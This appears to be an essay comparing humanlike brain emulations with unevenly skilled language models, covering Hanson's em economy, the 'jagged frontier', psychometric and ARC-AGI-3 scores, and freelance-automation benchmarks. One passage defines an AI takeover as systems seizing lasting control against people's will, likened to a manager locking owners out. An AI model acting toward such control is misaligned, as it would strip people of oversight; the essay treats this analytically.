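# Uneven language models and humanlike brain emulations: what the difference means for jobs, adoption and AI takeover

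## Two kinds of artificial worker

A brain emulation, or *em*, is a computer simulation of a particular human brain, accurate enough to do any mental task the original could do. A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of writing to predict text, which can then answer questions, write code and operate other software. Either could serve as an artificial worker, doing what people are now paid to do. Nobody has built an em, but employers already use language models.

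The order matters because the economist Robin Hanson's study of an economy run by artificial workers, probably the most detailed one, is about ems. His ems have all the skills of the people they were copied from. Language models know more than any single person across a vast range of subjects, but they still fail at some tasks that a junior office worker could do.

### Copying a brain

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that one technology, brain emulation, becomes cheap, and works out the consequences with standard results from economics, physics and the social sciences. Making an emulation, or "em", would require a scan that records a brain's cells and their connections in enough spatial and chemical detail. It would also require a model of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and a computer that can run the whole network of modelled cells at a reasonable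 price.

In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson explained brain emulation to the science writer John Horgan by comparing it with moving an old program to a new computer. An engineer can watch what the old program does, guess how it works and write a new one that behaves the same way. Or the engineer can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program unchanged. Writing an emulator doesn't require understanding the program. Similarly, the builders of an em would have to know how each type of cell processes signals, but not how billions of cells together do accountancy.

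None of the three technologies is good enough yet. Hanson expected them within roughly a century, and he thought the last to arrive would shape the transition. People would see the transition coming if cheap computers arrived last, but it would surprise them if cell models did.

Judging by the field's past rate of progress, Hanson also assumed that other AI software would be less than halfway to human-level abilities when ems arrive. The em economy depends on this assumption, because few employers would rent an em if other software could already do most jobs. He told Horgan that the scenario may not happen, and that any scenario with at least a one percent chance deserves a book. He also briefly discusses a variation in which AI software progresses faster, which now looks much closer to the actual course of events than his main scenario does.

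### What cheap copying does to an economy

Most of the em economy follows from the fact that anyone with spare hardware and permission can copy a trained worker. A firm in Hanson's world that wants another engineer rents a computer and copies one it already trusts, including the engineer's memories and habits. Today, the firm would have to recruit someone from elsewhere or wait years for a student to qualify.

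As long as an em's wage is well above the cost of the hardware needed to run it, somebody can profit by making another copy. Each copy adds to the supply of labour and lowers the wage, so copying stops being worthwhile only when the wage is close to the hardware cost. Hanson estimates that wages would fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once about 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds are available. The number of competitors presumably matters because the owner of the only scan could limit the copies and keep the wage up.

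Hanson calls all the copies of one original em a *clan*, and he expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Training costs little per worker, because one em can learn a job and a million copies can then do it. Much of the work goes to *spurs*, copies that start at the beginning of a workday and end or retire when it is over. Ems can also run at different speeds, because hardware cost is roughly proportional to speed over a wide range. Hanson's typical working em runs about a thousand times faster than a human. Since factories could make workers as fast as they make machines, he estimates that the economy might double every few weeks.

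In this scenario, biological humans can no longer earn wages. They live on what they own, somewhat as retirees do now. Their total wealth grows fast, even as their share of the world's wealth shrinks.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), objected that the whole analysis tacitly treats ems as fully human. He argued that an agnostic author would have given about half the book to the lives of biological people, and he put the actual share at closer to 2 percent. This is a fair complaint about the book's focus, but it doesn't undermine the wage argument. That argument requires only that the copy be complete enough to do everything the original person could do at work, whether or not anyone regards the em as a person.

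### Learning from everyone's writing

A language model starts as a neural network rather than a brain. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one). Given "the patient has a fever and a stiff", a good model puts most of its probability on "neck". In training, the error for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The error is about 0.1 when *p* = 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* = 0.01. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts all the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

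Predicting the next word well takes a great deal of knowledge. Knowing some medicine helps in predicting the next word of a case report, and the next line of a proof is hard to guess without knowing mathematics. A network trained to predict text therefore picks up much of what the writers knew.

To turn a program that continues text into a worker, developers train it further with *reinforcement learning*. They set tasks that they can score, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a repair to a program that must then pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts at each task, and training raises the probability of the steps that led to high scores and lowers the probability of the rest. Developers also use people's ratings of answers, mainly to make the model helpful and polite. A model trained only to imitate human writing would tend to level off somewhere near human performance,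 but practice on tasks that can be scored does not have that limit.

Ems and language models both imitate people in a sense, but an em reproduces one person, while a language model draws on the writing of millions of people, many of whom disagreed. The em has abilities that the person never put into words, such as noticing that a customer is about to lose patience. It also has the person's gaps, so an em of a tax lawyer knows no more organic chemistry than the lawyer did. A prompt can steer a language model towards one author's manner, but by default its predictions blend many possible authors. It can therefore contain more knowledge of law, chemistry and Portuguese than any individual has, but it does not reproduce any one person's full competence at a job.

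### Skill profiles and the word "jagged"

A *skill profile* describes how well a worker, human or artificial, does each of many kinds of task. People's profiles are uneven too, and a fine surgeon may be very bad at accounting. But people broadly agree on which tasks are hard, and someone who can do the hard version of a task can nearly always do the easy one. Interviews and examinations rely on this. An employer who watches a candidate solve a difficult problem assumes, usually correctly, that the candidate can also do simple tasks such as reading a calendar.

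A *jagged profile* is one whose highs and lows do not follow what people find easy or hard. The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues on knowledge workers' use of AI. It circulated as a working paper in September 2023 and appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026 (Harvard Business School, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026). Ethan Mollick, one of the co-authors, recalls how they coined "jagged frontier" in *The Shape of AI*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing. They used it to describe how AI did some work extremely well and other work extremely badly, regardless of how difficult people would expect the work to be.

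The term is slightly ambiguous. The paper's abstract uses it to mean that AI's help improves people's performance on some tasks and worsens it on others, even when the tasks seem about equally difficult and belong to the same workflow. Mollick's later post applies it to the AI's own ability, as does the definition of a jagged profile above. How well people perform with AI can differ from how well the AI performs alone, because they may catch its mistakes or be misled by them.

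When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was new, Mollick described language models as superhuman at differential diagnosis and able to do very hard mathematics, but poor at fairly simple visual puzzles and at running a vending machine. Such examples go out of date. Hard mathematics, for example, was a famous weakness when he and his colleagues chose their word for this unevenness. He still expects the unevenness to persist, and says a major source of it is that language models do not permanently learn from new tasks as a new employee does. An em would learn a job by doing it, because the person it emulates learned that way.

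### The whole employee

Although language models have a different origin from ems, much discussion of their future describes something very like an em. One version is the *drop-in worker*, an AI that can take over a remote employee's job without any change to the organisation around it. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner 2024), a series of essays by a former OpenAI employee, popularised the term "drop-in remote worker". In his account, chatbots become such workers through "unhobbling", which means giving them enough working memory to absorb the background to a job, more computation to think before answering, and full use of a computer.

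Aschenbrenner also measures AI against humans. He describes the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's models, as a climb from roughly a preschooler to roughly a smart high-schooler, and expects another jump of that size by 2027. Age summarizes a child's abilities reasonably well because they develop more or less together, but it is a much poorer summary of a program that can discuss contract law and still lose count of the items in a list. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized—Part 2*, he also estimates that a few more years of growth in computing capacity would be enough to run as many as 100 million human equivalents, enough to automate AI research. This is Hanson's scenario of a trained worker copied many times, with a language model in place of the scanned brain.

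*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei 2024) presents the other well-known version. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a model that surpasses a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and has every interface available to a person working remotely. It takes on assignments lasting hours, days or weeks "in the way a smart employee would". Millions of instances run at once, at 10 to 100 times human speed, and they can work separately or together as human colleagues do. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In biology, he imagines a virtual biologist who does everything biologists do, rather than a tool for analysing data.

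Amodei is defining a future system, so the failings of present models do not refute him. He also sees many obstacles: experiments take time, data are scarce, some systems are chaotic, laws and habits change slowly, and physics sets limits. But nearly all of these lie outside the worker, and he says little about an AI worker that is brilliant at one part of the job and unreliable at the next.

Amodei used the phrase again in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that he thought such systems might be one to two years away. In a personal blog post, *I Think AGI Just Happened*, Miessler says the best definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a product that one can install and then treat as a knowledge worker. Miessler supposes that integration with office software had been missing, rather than a better model. One blogger's impression is weak evidence about what the product can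 do, but it does show how naturally people measure AI progress in whole employees.

### Replacing people, helping them and displacing them

Whether someone loses a job to a machine depends on how the machine's work relates to theirs. A machine is a *substitute* for a worker when it does the worker's task instead, as a dishwasher does for someone who washed plates by hand. It is a *complement* when its output makes the worker's task more valuable. In Amodei's example, an air force with no spare planes gains little from hiring more pilots, but adding planes makes each pilot more valuable. An em is almost by definition a substitute, since it can do all the mental work of the person it was copied from. A language model can be a substitute for one of a worker's tasks and a complement to another.

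A machine that could replace someone does not do so the day it becomes available, because it first has to spread through firms and households. This spread is called *diffusion*, and it can be slow. Shops sold dishwashers for decades before most kitchens had one. Amodei expects AI as capable as all humans within two years, but according to a second report in Fortune (2026), he predicts that it will displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years, because the capability will take time to spread.

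A *takeover*, as distinct from machines taking people's jobs, means AI systems gaining lasting control over human affairs against the will of the people they displace. For example, the hired manager of a family shop might change the locks and keep the owners out for good. If the owners had only let the manager keep the books, they could still take them back. The image of a country is relevant here too, because a country normally contains all the kinds of people it needs to keep itself going, from engineers to electricians. A population of ems with bodies or robots to control might also contain them, but it is much less clear that a million copies of one language model would.

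Hanson's conclusions about wages and growth, and much of the talk of drop-in workers, depend on the assumption that artificial workers will arrive with the full range of human abilities. The language models we have are much better at some tasks than at others. How does this unevenness affect jobs, the pace of adoption and the prospect of an AI takeover?

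## What a brain emulation would inherit from its human original

Hanson expects ems to arrive with the full range of human abilities because their makers would copy a brain without understanding it. The argument has four steps:

1. A person's many skills share much of the same machinery in the brain.
2. A faithful copy reproduces all of this machinery, including the parts that nobody understands.
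3. The makers understand types of cell rather than skills, so they cannot pick out the accountancy and leave the small talk.
4. The first em that works properly can therefore do all the mental work its original could do.

A faithful copy would keep everything, almost by definition. Hanson expects an em to have even the person's mental habits and style. An unfaithful copy is harder to predict. A stroke can take away someone's speech and spare most of their other abilities, so a bad model of one type of cell might also damage some skills much more than others. Early, faulty emulations could well have uneven abilities. Hanson's scenario begins after engineers have fixed such faults, and in a later blog post Hanson calls ems an "all-or-nothing tech".

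The claim about shared machinery is less obvious, and he has written a separate essay on it.

### Brain software and written software

In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, Hanson treats brain structures as a kind of software and uses two ideas from programming to compare them with the programs people write. Software is *modular* when its parts depend little on each other, so that changing one part requires few changes elsewhere. It is *abstract* when one general routine does the work of many similar ones. For example, a program with a single routine for handling dates is more abstract than one with separate date code for each screen.

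Programmers have plenty of storage, so when they can't find existing code that nearly does the job, they write new code and limit its links to the rest of the program. The result is modular but not very well organised. As people adapt it to new conditions, it becomes fragile and harder to change, which Hanson calls *rot*, and eventually somebody writes a replacement from scratch.

Evolution could not add abilities to the brain as freely as programmers add new code, because brain tissue takes up space and uses a lot of energy, and a brain has no software separate from its hardware. A new ability required more tissue, the loss of an old ability, or more efficient use of existing tissue. Hanson argues that, over a very long time, this produced software that is much better integrated and more abstract than anything people write, but also less modular, so few pieces of it would do anything useful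 alone. The same history would explain why brains tolerate local damage and why the evolved systems that people learn with show little sign of rot.

Hanson says he found little earlier work on the question, and his essay offers an untested explanation that fits several known differences. He proposes testing its prediction that software written by other software is even more modular than software written by people, and rots faster. He had not found the data to do this, but a reader replied that programmers rarely edit such generated code by hand and instead generate it again. This is weak support, since regenerating code takes almost no effort and programmers would probably do it however well the code was organised.

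A bigger gap is that the essay compares brains with programs that people write, and mentions only in passing that some software comes from the statistical analysis of large datasets. Language models are made that way, and each one holds all its skills in a single network. Hanson's contrast may explain why a brain emulation would be complete, but it can't show that a language model must be less integrated than a brain.

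### Modules in the brain

In *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, a review of neuroscience, evolutionary biology and AI research, Salatiello (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that brains are modular. A system is modular in this sense if its parts are strongly connected internally and only weakly connected to each other. Modules typically specialise and work independently, exchanging information when necessary. Salatiello thinks modularity is central to people's ability to learn efficiently and to apply what they learn in new situations.

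Hanson and Salatiello disagree most sharply about how limits on space and energy affect modularity. Hanson argues that these limits led brains away from it. Salatiello cites simulations in which networks became modular when connections were penalised, even in an environment that never changed. In other simulations, networks became modular when their environment kept changing but the sub-problems stayed the same. One theory is that modular organisms evolve more easily because a mutation can improve one part without harming the others.

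Both accounts may be right, because they concern different limits on the brain. Long connections take a lot of energy and material, which favours clusters of cells that connect mainly to their neighbours. Brain tissue as a whole also takes a lot of both, which favours using the same cluster for many purposes. A brain could therefore have clear modules and still need most of them for almost any job. Hanson's claim is also only comparative, since he accepts that brains have identifiable parts.

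The dispute over modularity matters little for a whole-brain em, because a complete copy of a modular brain contains every module. It matters more for what firms could sell before anyone can run a whole brain. If some modules work largely by themselves, a firm might emulate only the visual system and sell it as a component for other machines. Some human abilities would then arrive separately, before a complete em exists.

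### The limits that come with the skills

A complete copy of a person's brain would also have that person's limitations. Most computers store information in one place and process it in another, so an engineer can add storage without changing anything else. Brains don't have this separation, according to Hanson, so enlarging an emulation's memory would presumably mean altering the emulation itself. It could still keep notes and look things up, as people do.

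A brain emulation, or em, would also inherit the limits of human attention. A brain recognises sights and sounds in parallel, but it works through an unfamiliar problem one step at a time, with the whole brain contributing to each step. Copying an em creates a second worker, but it doesn't let either copy follow two trains of thought at once. The copies start with the same memories but diverge immediately, so they then have to tell each other what they have learned.

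An em running at a thousand times human speed would still need to sleep, but eight hours' sleep would take about 29 seconds. In his book, Hanson suggests a working day of perhaps 12 hours as the em experiences them. He estimates that using spurs, the copies that end with the workday, cuts costs by a factor of two or three, presumably in part because the employer doesn't pay for their evenings and nights. But the employer loses whatever the spur learned during the day.

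Ems would age mentally even though their hardware could run indefinitely. Hanson expects productivity to peak at a subjective age of 50 or more, depending on the job. But he thinks brains, like other complex systems, become inflexible as they adapt to particular conditions. Within a few subjective centuries, an em could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire. An em running at a thousand times human speed would live 300 subjective years in about 110 days. An employer could go back to an archived copy of the same worker, who would be more flexible but would know nothing of the career since then.

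Ems would also want things. Horgan asked where an artificial intelligence's desires would come from, and Hanson answered that ems would have mostly the same range of desires as humans, even where those desires no longer serve a purpose. An em engineer might still want friends, status and a holiday. (Such motives matter for takeover too, and a later section returns to them.)

In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Alexander on Age of Em*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander predicted that owners would not leave these traits in place, but would drug and alter ems until they thought only about the task in front of them. Hanson replied that many apparent distractions are part of being productive. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. People whose minds wander can notice problems that nobody assigned, and those who attend only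 to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships.

This evidence comes from unaltered people, so it can't rule out a useful alteration that nobody has tried. But Hanson's view allows for a limited set of tweaks to ems. He expects these to reduce inclinations, such as the interest in art, sex or parenting, more often than they remove a major human capacity.

### Choosing whom to copy

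The em workforce would not resemble the general population. Hanson told Horgan that most ems would descend from the few hundred people who prove most productive in the em world. He gave the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy a similar figure, but the book's figure was 1,000 clans.

Running a brain emulation (an "em") of a mediocre accountant costs as much as running one of an excellent accountant. Firms today hire mediocre accountants because the excellent ones are busy, but they could copy an excellent em even when it was busy. If wages barely cover hardware, an em that gets a fifth less done per hour than the best may not earn enough to pay for its own computer. Hanson concludes that typical ems would be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He also expects them to be unusually conscientious, agreeable and calm, and to get up early.

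Selection continues during training. Employers would want their trainees' results to vary a lot, because they can copy the best one and ignore the others, but they would want little variation among working ems. The first scans would destroy the brain, and Hanson expects makers to choose originals at the peak of their careers. Later they would choose promising young people, who are better able to learn.

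The em workforce would consist of chosen specialists, each with a complete human mind. An em who spends its life on patent disputes could still follow a conversation and notice that a colleague is upset. Employers could cover the gaps in its knowledge by copying it along with specialists in other fields, and they would not have to test it for basic abilities such as counting.

### Getting a body

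All of this concerns mental work. For physical work, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* assumes that ems have a "well-engineered android body" and concludes that they could then do all human physical tasks, but it doesn't discuss how to build such a body.

That paper relies heavily on the assumption. Its simplest model sets total labour at *L* = *H* + *U*, where *H* is human labour and *U* is the labour of machines intelligent enough to substitute for people. Because the model adds the two, a unit of machine labour can replace a unit of human labour anywhere in the economy, including in plumbing.

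A brain scan would supply some of what a plumber needs, such as knowing where a pipe probably leaks and how hard to turn a wrench. But it would miss the spinal cord, where Salatiello describes modules that hold reusable patterns of muscle activation, so the brain doesn't have to control each muscle separately. The makers would have to emulate the spinal cord too, design the android's controls to behave like one, or have the em learn to move again. Relearning seems feasible, since people learn to operate excavators and artificial limbs, and if one em relearned, copies made from it afterward would already have the skill.

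A fast em would also struggle to control a human-sized body. Hanson calculates that the size of body an em can naturally control shrinks in proportion to the em's speed, so an em running at a thousand times human speed would suit a body about a millimetre tall. If it operated a human-sized arm, a half-second reach would feel like more than eight minutes. An em that repairs houses would therefore probably run near human speed, giving up one of its main advantages.

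Hanson writes in the blog post on all-or-nothing technology that machines took over physical work gradually, with no single general machine doing it all, and that people still do many important tasks by hand. Robot bodies might well take over the remaining physical work just as gradually. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson guesses that perhaps 20 percent of ems would do physical tasks, so a shortage of good bodies would not stop most ems from working. But it could hold back the rest of the economy, because if ems are bad at any crucial task, people will have to do it at their usual pace (Caplan 2016). People might then still earn wages as plumbers for some time after ems had taken over office work, contrary to Hanson's scenario.

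### Would the makers prefer docile workers?

Caplan objected mainly to Hanson's view of which humans would be copied. He asked why makers wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, who work all the time, have almost no personal life and never complain. Hanson predicts em friendships, politics and religion by analogy with ordinary people, and the analogy fails if ems descend from very unusual ones. In a ten-point summary of his views, Caplan added that ems would then differ only modestly from other advanced AI.

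Caplan (2016) later argued that most people would not regard ems as human, and neither would the law. Humans would initially decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in, so they could choose to enslave them. He claims that the only selfish reason not to enslave a worker is that the owner doesn't know how much the worker can really do. With ems, an owner could find out by testing a few dozen copies under extreme threats, then demand the same output from all the others. Copying docile people would reduce owners' costs further, since Caplan notes that owners need not spend resources on frightening docile slaves. He expects most ems, though not all, to be effectively slaves "with little human personality".

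Hanson mainly replies that the most productive people he knows are nothing like docile slaves. *Caplan on Age of Em* argues that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical labour, and that employers who want creativity, careful thought or initiative mostly use other incentives. *The Future of Slavery* reports that docility correlates with agreeableness, which helps in most jobs, but even more strongly with neuroticism, which hurts. Hanson also points out that the first scans would kill the people scanned. These people would be successful volunteers in a world that forbids slavery, and they would hardly volunteer if they expected to wake up as slaves.

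Caplan was not persuaded, because the research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit. His counterexample is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists did very complex work quickly and in fear of execution. It is only one case, but it shows that people can do difficult work under fear. His claim about information looks weaker. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, noted that a typical em would experience three or four years between an owner's daily checks. Testing copies in advance shows what they can do on the test, but is much weaker evidence of how they would handle years of unsupervised work on problems nobody foresaw.

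The history of slavery doesn't settle the matter. Hanson's review found that owners tended to give slaves in complex jobs more discretion and sometimes let them keep part of their earnings, but *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen, 2016) objects that some of the review's statements are wrong. Hanson concedes that if the law allowed slavery and someone enslaved even one productive em, copies of that em could fill a whole sector.

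Choosing docile originals changes the temperament of the workforce, but a docile person still has a full set of human abilities. Caplan's ems could therefore be as broadly skilled as Hanson's, though much more miserable if they are conscious, which Caplan doubts. But if makers want ems with very little personality, they could lose skills that ordinary jobs require, such as persuading a customer, disagreeing with a bad plan and noticing what the boss forgot. Makers could remove the inconvenient traits and keep the useful ones only if the two are separable in the brain, and Hanson's integration argument is a reason to doubt that they are. They might still find a few brilliant people who are naturally submissive, and Caplan can reasonably say that this is enough, since only a few hundred originals are needed.

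### Even by whose standard?

Describing an em's profile as complete and a language model's as jagged uses human beings as the standard. The definition of a jagged profile makes this explicit, and a faithful em meets the standard almost automatically.

People's abilities look very uneven when compared with a pocket calculator's. Someone can recognise a friend from behind in a crowd, which computers could not do for decades, yet take several minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers and get the answer wrong. According to Hanson's account of brain software, this is because a person uses an entire brain for each step of a simple sequence, while ordinary software can carry out the same steps with far fewer resources.

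The comparison is symmetrical. For each kind of task that both can do, let *h* be the number a person completes in an hour and *m* the number a machine completes. One natural measure of the machine's unevenness by the human standard is the variance of log(*m*/*h*) across kinds of task. The person's unevenness by the machine's standard is the variance of log(*h*/*m*), which is the same because reversing the sign of a quantity doesn't change its variance. On this measure, jaggedness is a relation between two workers rather than a property of either one.

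People's abilities seem even to other people partly because their brains are similar, and partly because people designed the tasks to suit themselves. Forms have a manageable number of boxes, shifts end before most workers are exhausted, and jobs don't require reciting a telephone directory from memory. An em would fit into these jobs because its original did. Hanson adds that each kind of software, brains included, coordinates more easily with its own kind, so brains tend to keep tasks that are surrounded by other work brains do.

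The human standard is therefore sensible for judging who could take over existing jobs, but less useful for judging what a machine could do in a workplace designed for machines. Some warehouses already have areas laid out for robots, where a person would be slow and in the way.

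## Where language models exceed people and where they fail

Psychologists have tested human abilities for more than a century, and their tests offer one way to compare a language model with a person. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) applied such tests to OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5. They define AGI as an AI that is at least as good as a well-educated adult at every mental ability such an adult has.

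### A test designed for people

The tests follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which is based on factor analysis. In this method, psychologists give many people different tests and look for scores that rise and fall together. If people who are good at remembering lists are usually good at remembering stories too, the two skills probably belong to one broader ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory and weighted them equally in the total score. They divided each into narrower abilities and supplied sample tasks, so anyone can grade a model by hand. They also recommend rewording the questions, because AI companies sometimes train their models on material very similar to the tests.

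| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

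GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. A sample memory task is to recall the name of someone met yesterday. GPT-5's performance was also uneven within some of the areas where it got middling scores. Its 4 points for retrieving memories all came from fluency, such as quickly listing uses for a pencil. It got 0 out of 4 for accuracy, because it often made things up. In vision, it got half the points for perceiving images but none for reasoning about them, such as working out which flat shape folds into a cube.

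An accurate em would by definition get the same scores as its original, except that a fast em would do better on speed. Its total could be below 100, because Hendrycks and colleagues reserve 100 for someone who has mastered everything in the tests, which takes much more than a college degree. But a healthy adult's em would never score 10 for mathematics and 0 for remembering the previous day.

As of August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for these two models, so the table describes the state of the art in late 2025. At least one of the weaknesses persisted in GPT-5.5. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that the model led rankings for coding and overall intelligence but had difficulty distinguishing questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

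The total can also mislead. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that it is a plain average, so a high score in one ability makes up for a low score in another. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, GPT-5's total would be zero because one of its memory scores is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with a score of 90 and no long-term memory would be severely limited, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

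*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the test for taking its ten abilities from an existing theory, since nobody can drop the inconvenient ones after seeing a model's results. It also notes that the test covers many areas of ability but does not require a system to apply its abilities in new conditions.

In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that human tests contain unstated assumptions, such as that the candidate has not memorised thousands of books. A person's skill at one thing often predicts their skill at similar things, but she thinks this is not true of AI. One of her examples is a word problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size is irrelevant, and the answer is 190. In 2025, researchers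 at Apple found that irrelevant remarks like this made every model they tested do substantially worse. Newer models may well ignore such remarks, but a mathematics score alone would not have revealed this weakness.

### Measuring the highs as well as the lows

Full marks in the psychometric test mean only that a model is as good as a very able adult, so the test cannot show how far a model exceeds people. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a scale that continues above the human level. For each task, they take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ* and divide by the standard deviation *σ* of human scores:

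*z* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on a mathematics competition in which human experts averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so it was 1.99 standard deviations above their average. It scored 41 percent on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, where people averaged 64.2 percent with a standard deviation of 22.8, so it was 1.02 standard deviations below their average. If human scores follow a normal distribution, the model was in roughly the top 3 percent of experts at mathematics and the bottom 16 percent of people at visual puzzles.

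Morris and colleagues define a model's *jaggedness index* as the standard deviation of its *z*-scores across tasks. The index is zero if the model has the same *z*-score on every task, however far above or below people that score is. With two tasks, it is half the difference between the *z*-scores, which gives 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Two tasks are far too few to characterise a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration.

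An em would not score zero on this index either, because the person it was copied from would have uneven abilities too. Morris and colleagues compare models with the average of many people for this reason. Still, an em's strengths and weaknesses would be within the range that employers are used to.

Morris and colleagues suggest capping *z* at 3 in either direction so that one extreme result doesn't swamp the others, but the cap hides differences at the top of the scale. A model that is slightly better than nearly everyone at one task and far better at another would get a 3 for both, and the index would rate its performance on them as even.

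### Research mathematics and puzzle games

FrontierMath is a collection of hundreds of mathematics problems, from undergraduate to research level, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98. Most people could not solve any Tier 4 problem, and a professional mathematician would struggle with those outside their own specialty.

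ARC-AGI-3 tests a much more ordinary skill, which is learning to play simple turn-based games without instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win. The non-profit ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and reports that people can solve all of them. In May 2026, two of the best language models could solve almost none. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

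OpenAI was puzzled when its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also did badly. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and had beaten a Pokémon game. OpenAI then changed the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. The new harness let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the older parts of a long session. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The Decoder reported that its overall score rose to 38.3 percent.

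Astra's results depend on the harness even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores:

- **62.7 percent** with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write.
- **99.9 percent** with a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long sessions.

With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 percent of levels. This comparison slightly favors people, because ARC Prize calculated the human median only from players who completed the level.

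ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But the higher score is probably the better guide to what Astra can do at work, because an employer can use the same memory features. People and ems can remember their reasoning from one move to the next without a harness. Most of the gap between Astra and people on these games seems to have come from Astra losing its reasoning between moves, since it could work out nearly all the games once it stopped doing so.

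Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. For example, a model with no lasting memory can keep a long record of recent events in its context window. They expect this to fail when a job requires days or weeks of accumulated experience, which short games do not test.

Some workarounds are much narrower than others. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, and 0 percent on an unfamiliar game. Astra's memory features, however, work across all the games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some researchers still attribute Astra's record scores to heavy optimisation of its instructions rather than to general intelligence. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that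 its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

ARC-AGI-3 was the standard example of something easy for people and nearly impossible for language models, but within four months it had become a much weaker example. Ordinary computer use may be a better one. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6 percent of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Astra may do considerably better, since OpenAI claims it leads the field in computer use.

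### Whole freelance jobs

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 real freelance projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork to find out how often an AI can do a complete paid job. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, worth over $140,000, in 23 fields including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *AI打工大排行* (2026).

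The AI receives the same client brief and files as the freelancer and has to deliver finished work. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

In the first results, from October 2025, the best system, Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects to a professional standard, or six out of 240, according to United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*. GPT-5, which scored 57 out of 100 on the psychometric test, completed only 1.7 percent.

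The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026. The first published figure, 16.1 percent, covered only 218 projects because American export controls had interrupted the evaluation. Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking of 10 November 2026 with 41.3 percent, or 99 projects. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) gives 21.3 percent for the runner-up, Claude Opus 5.5, and 20.8 percent for Astra.

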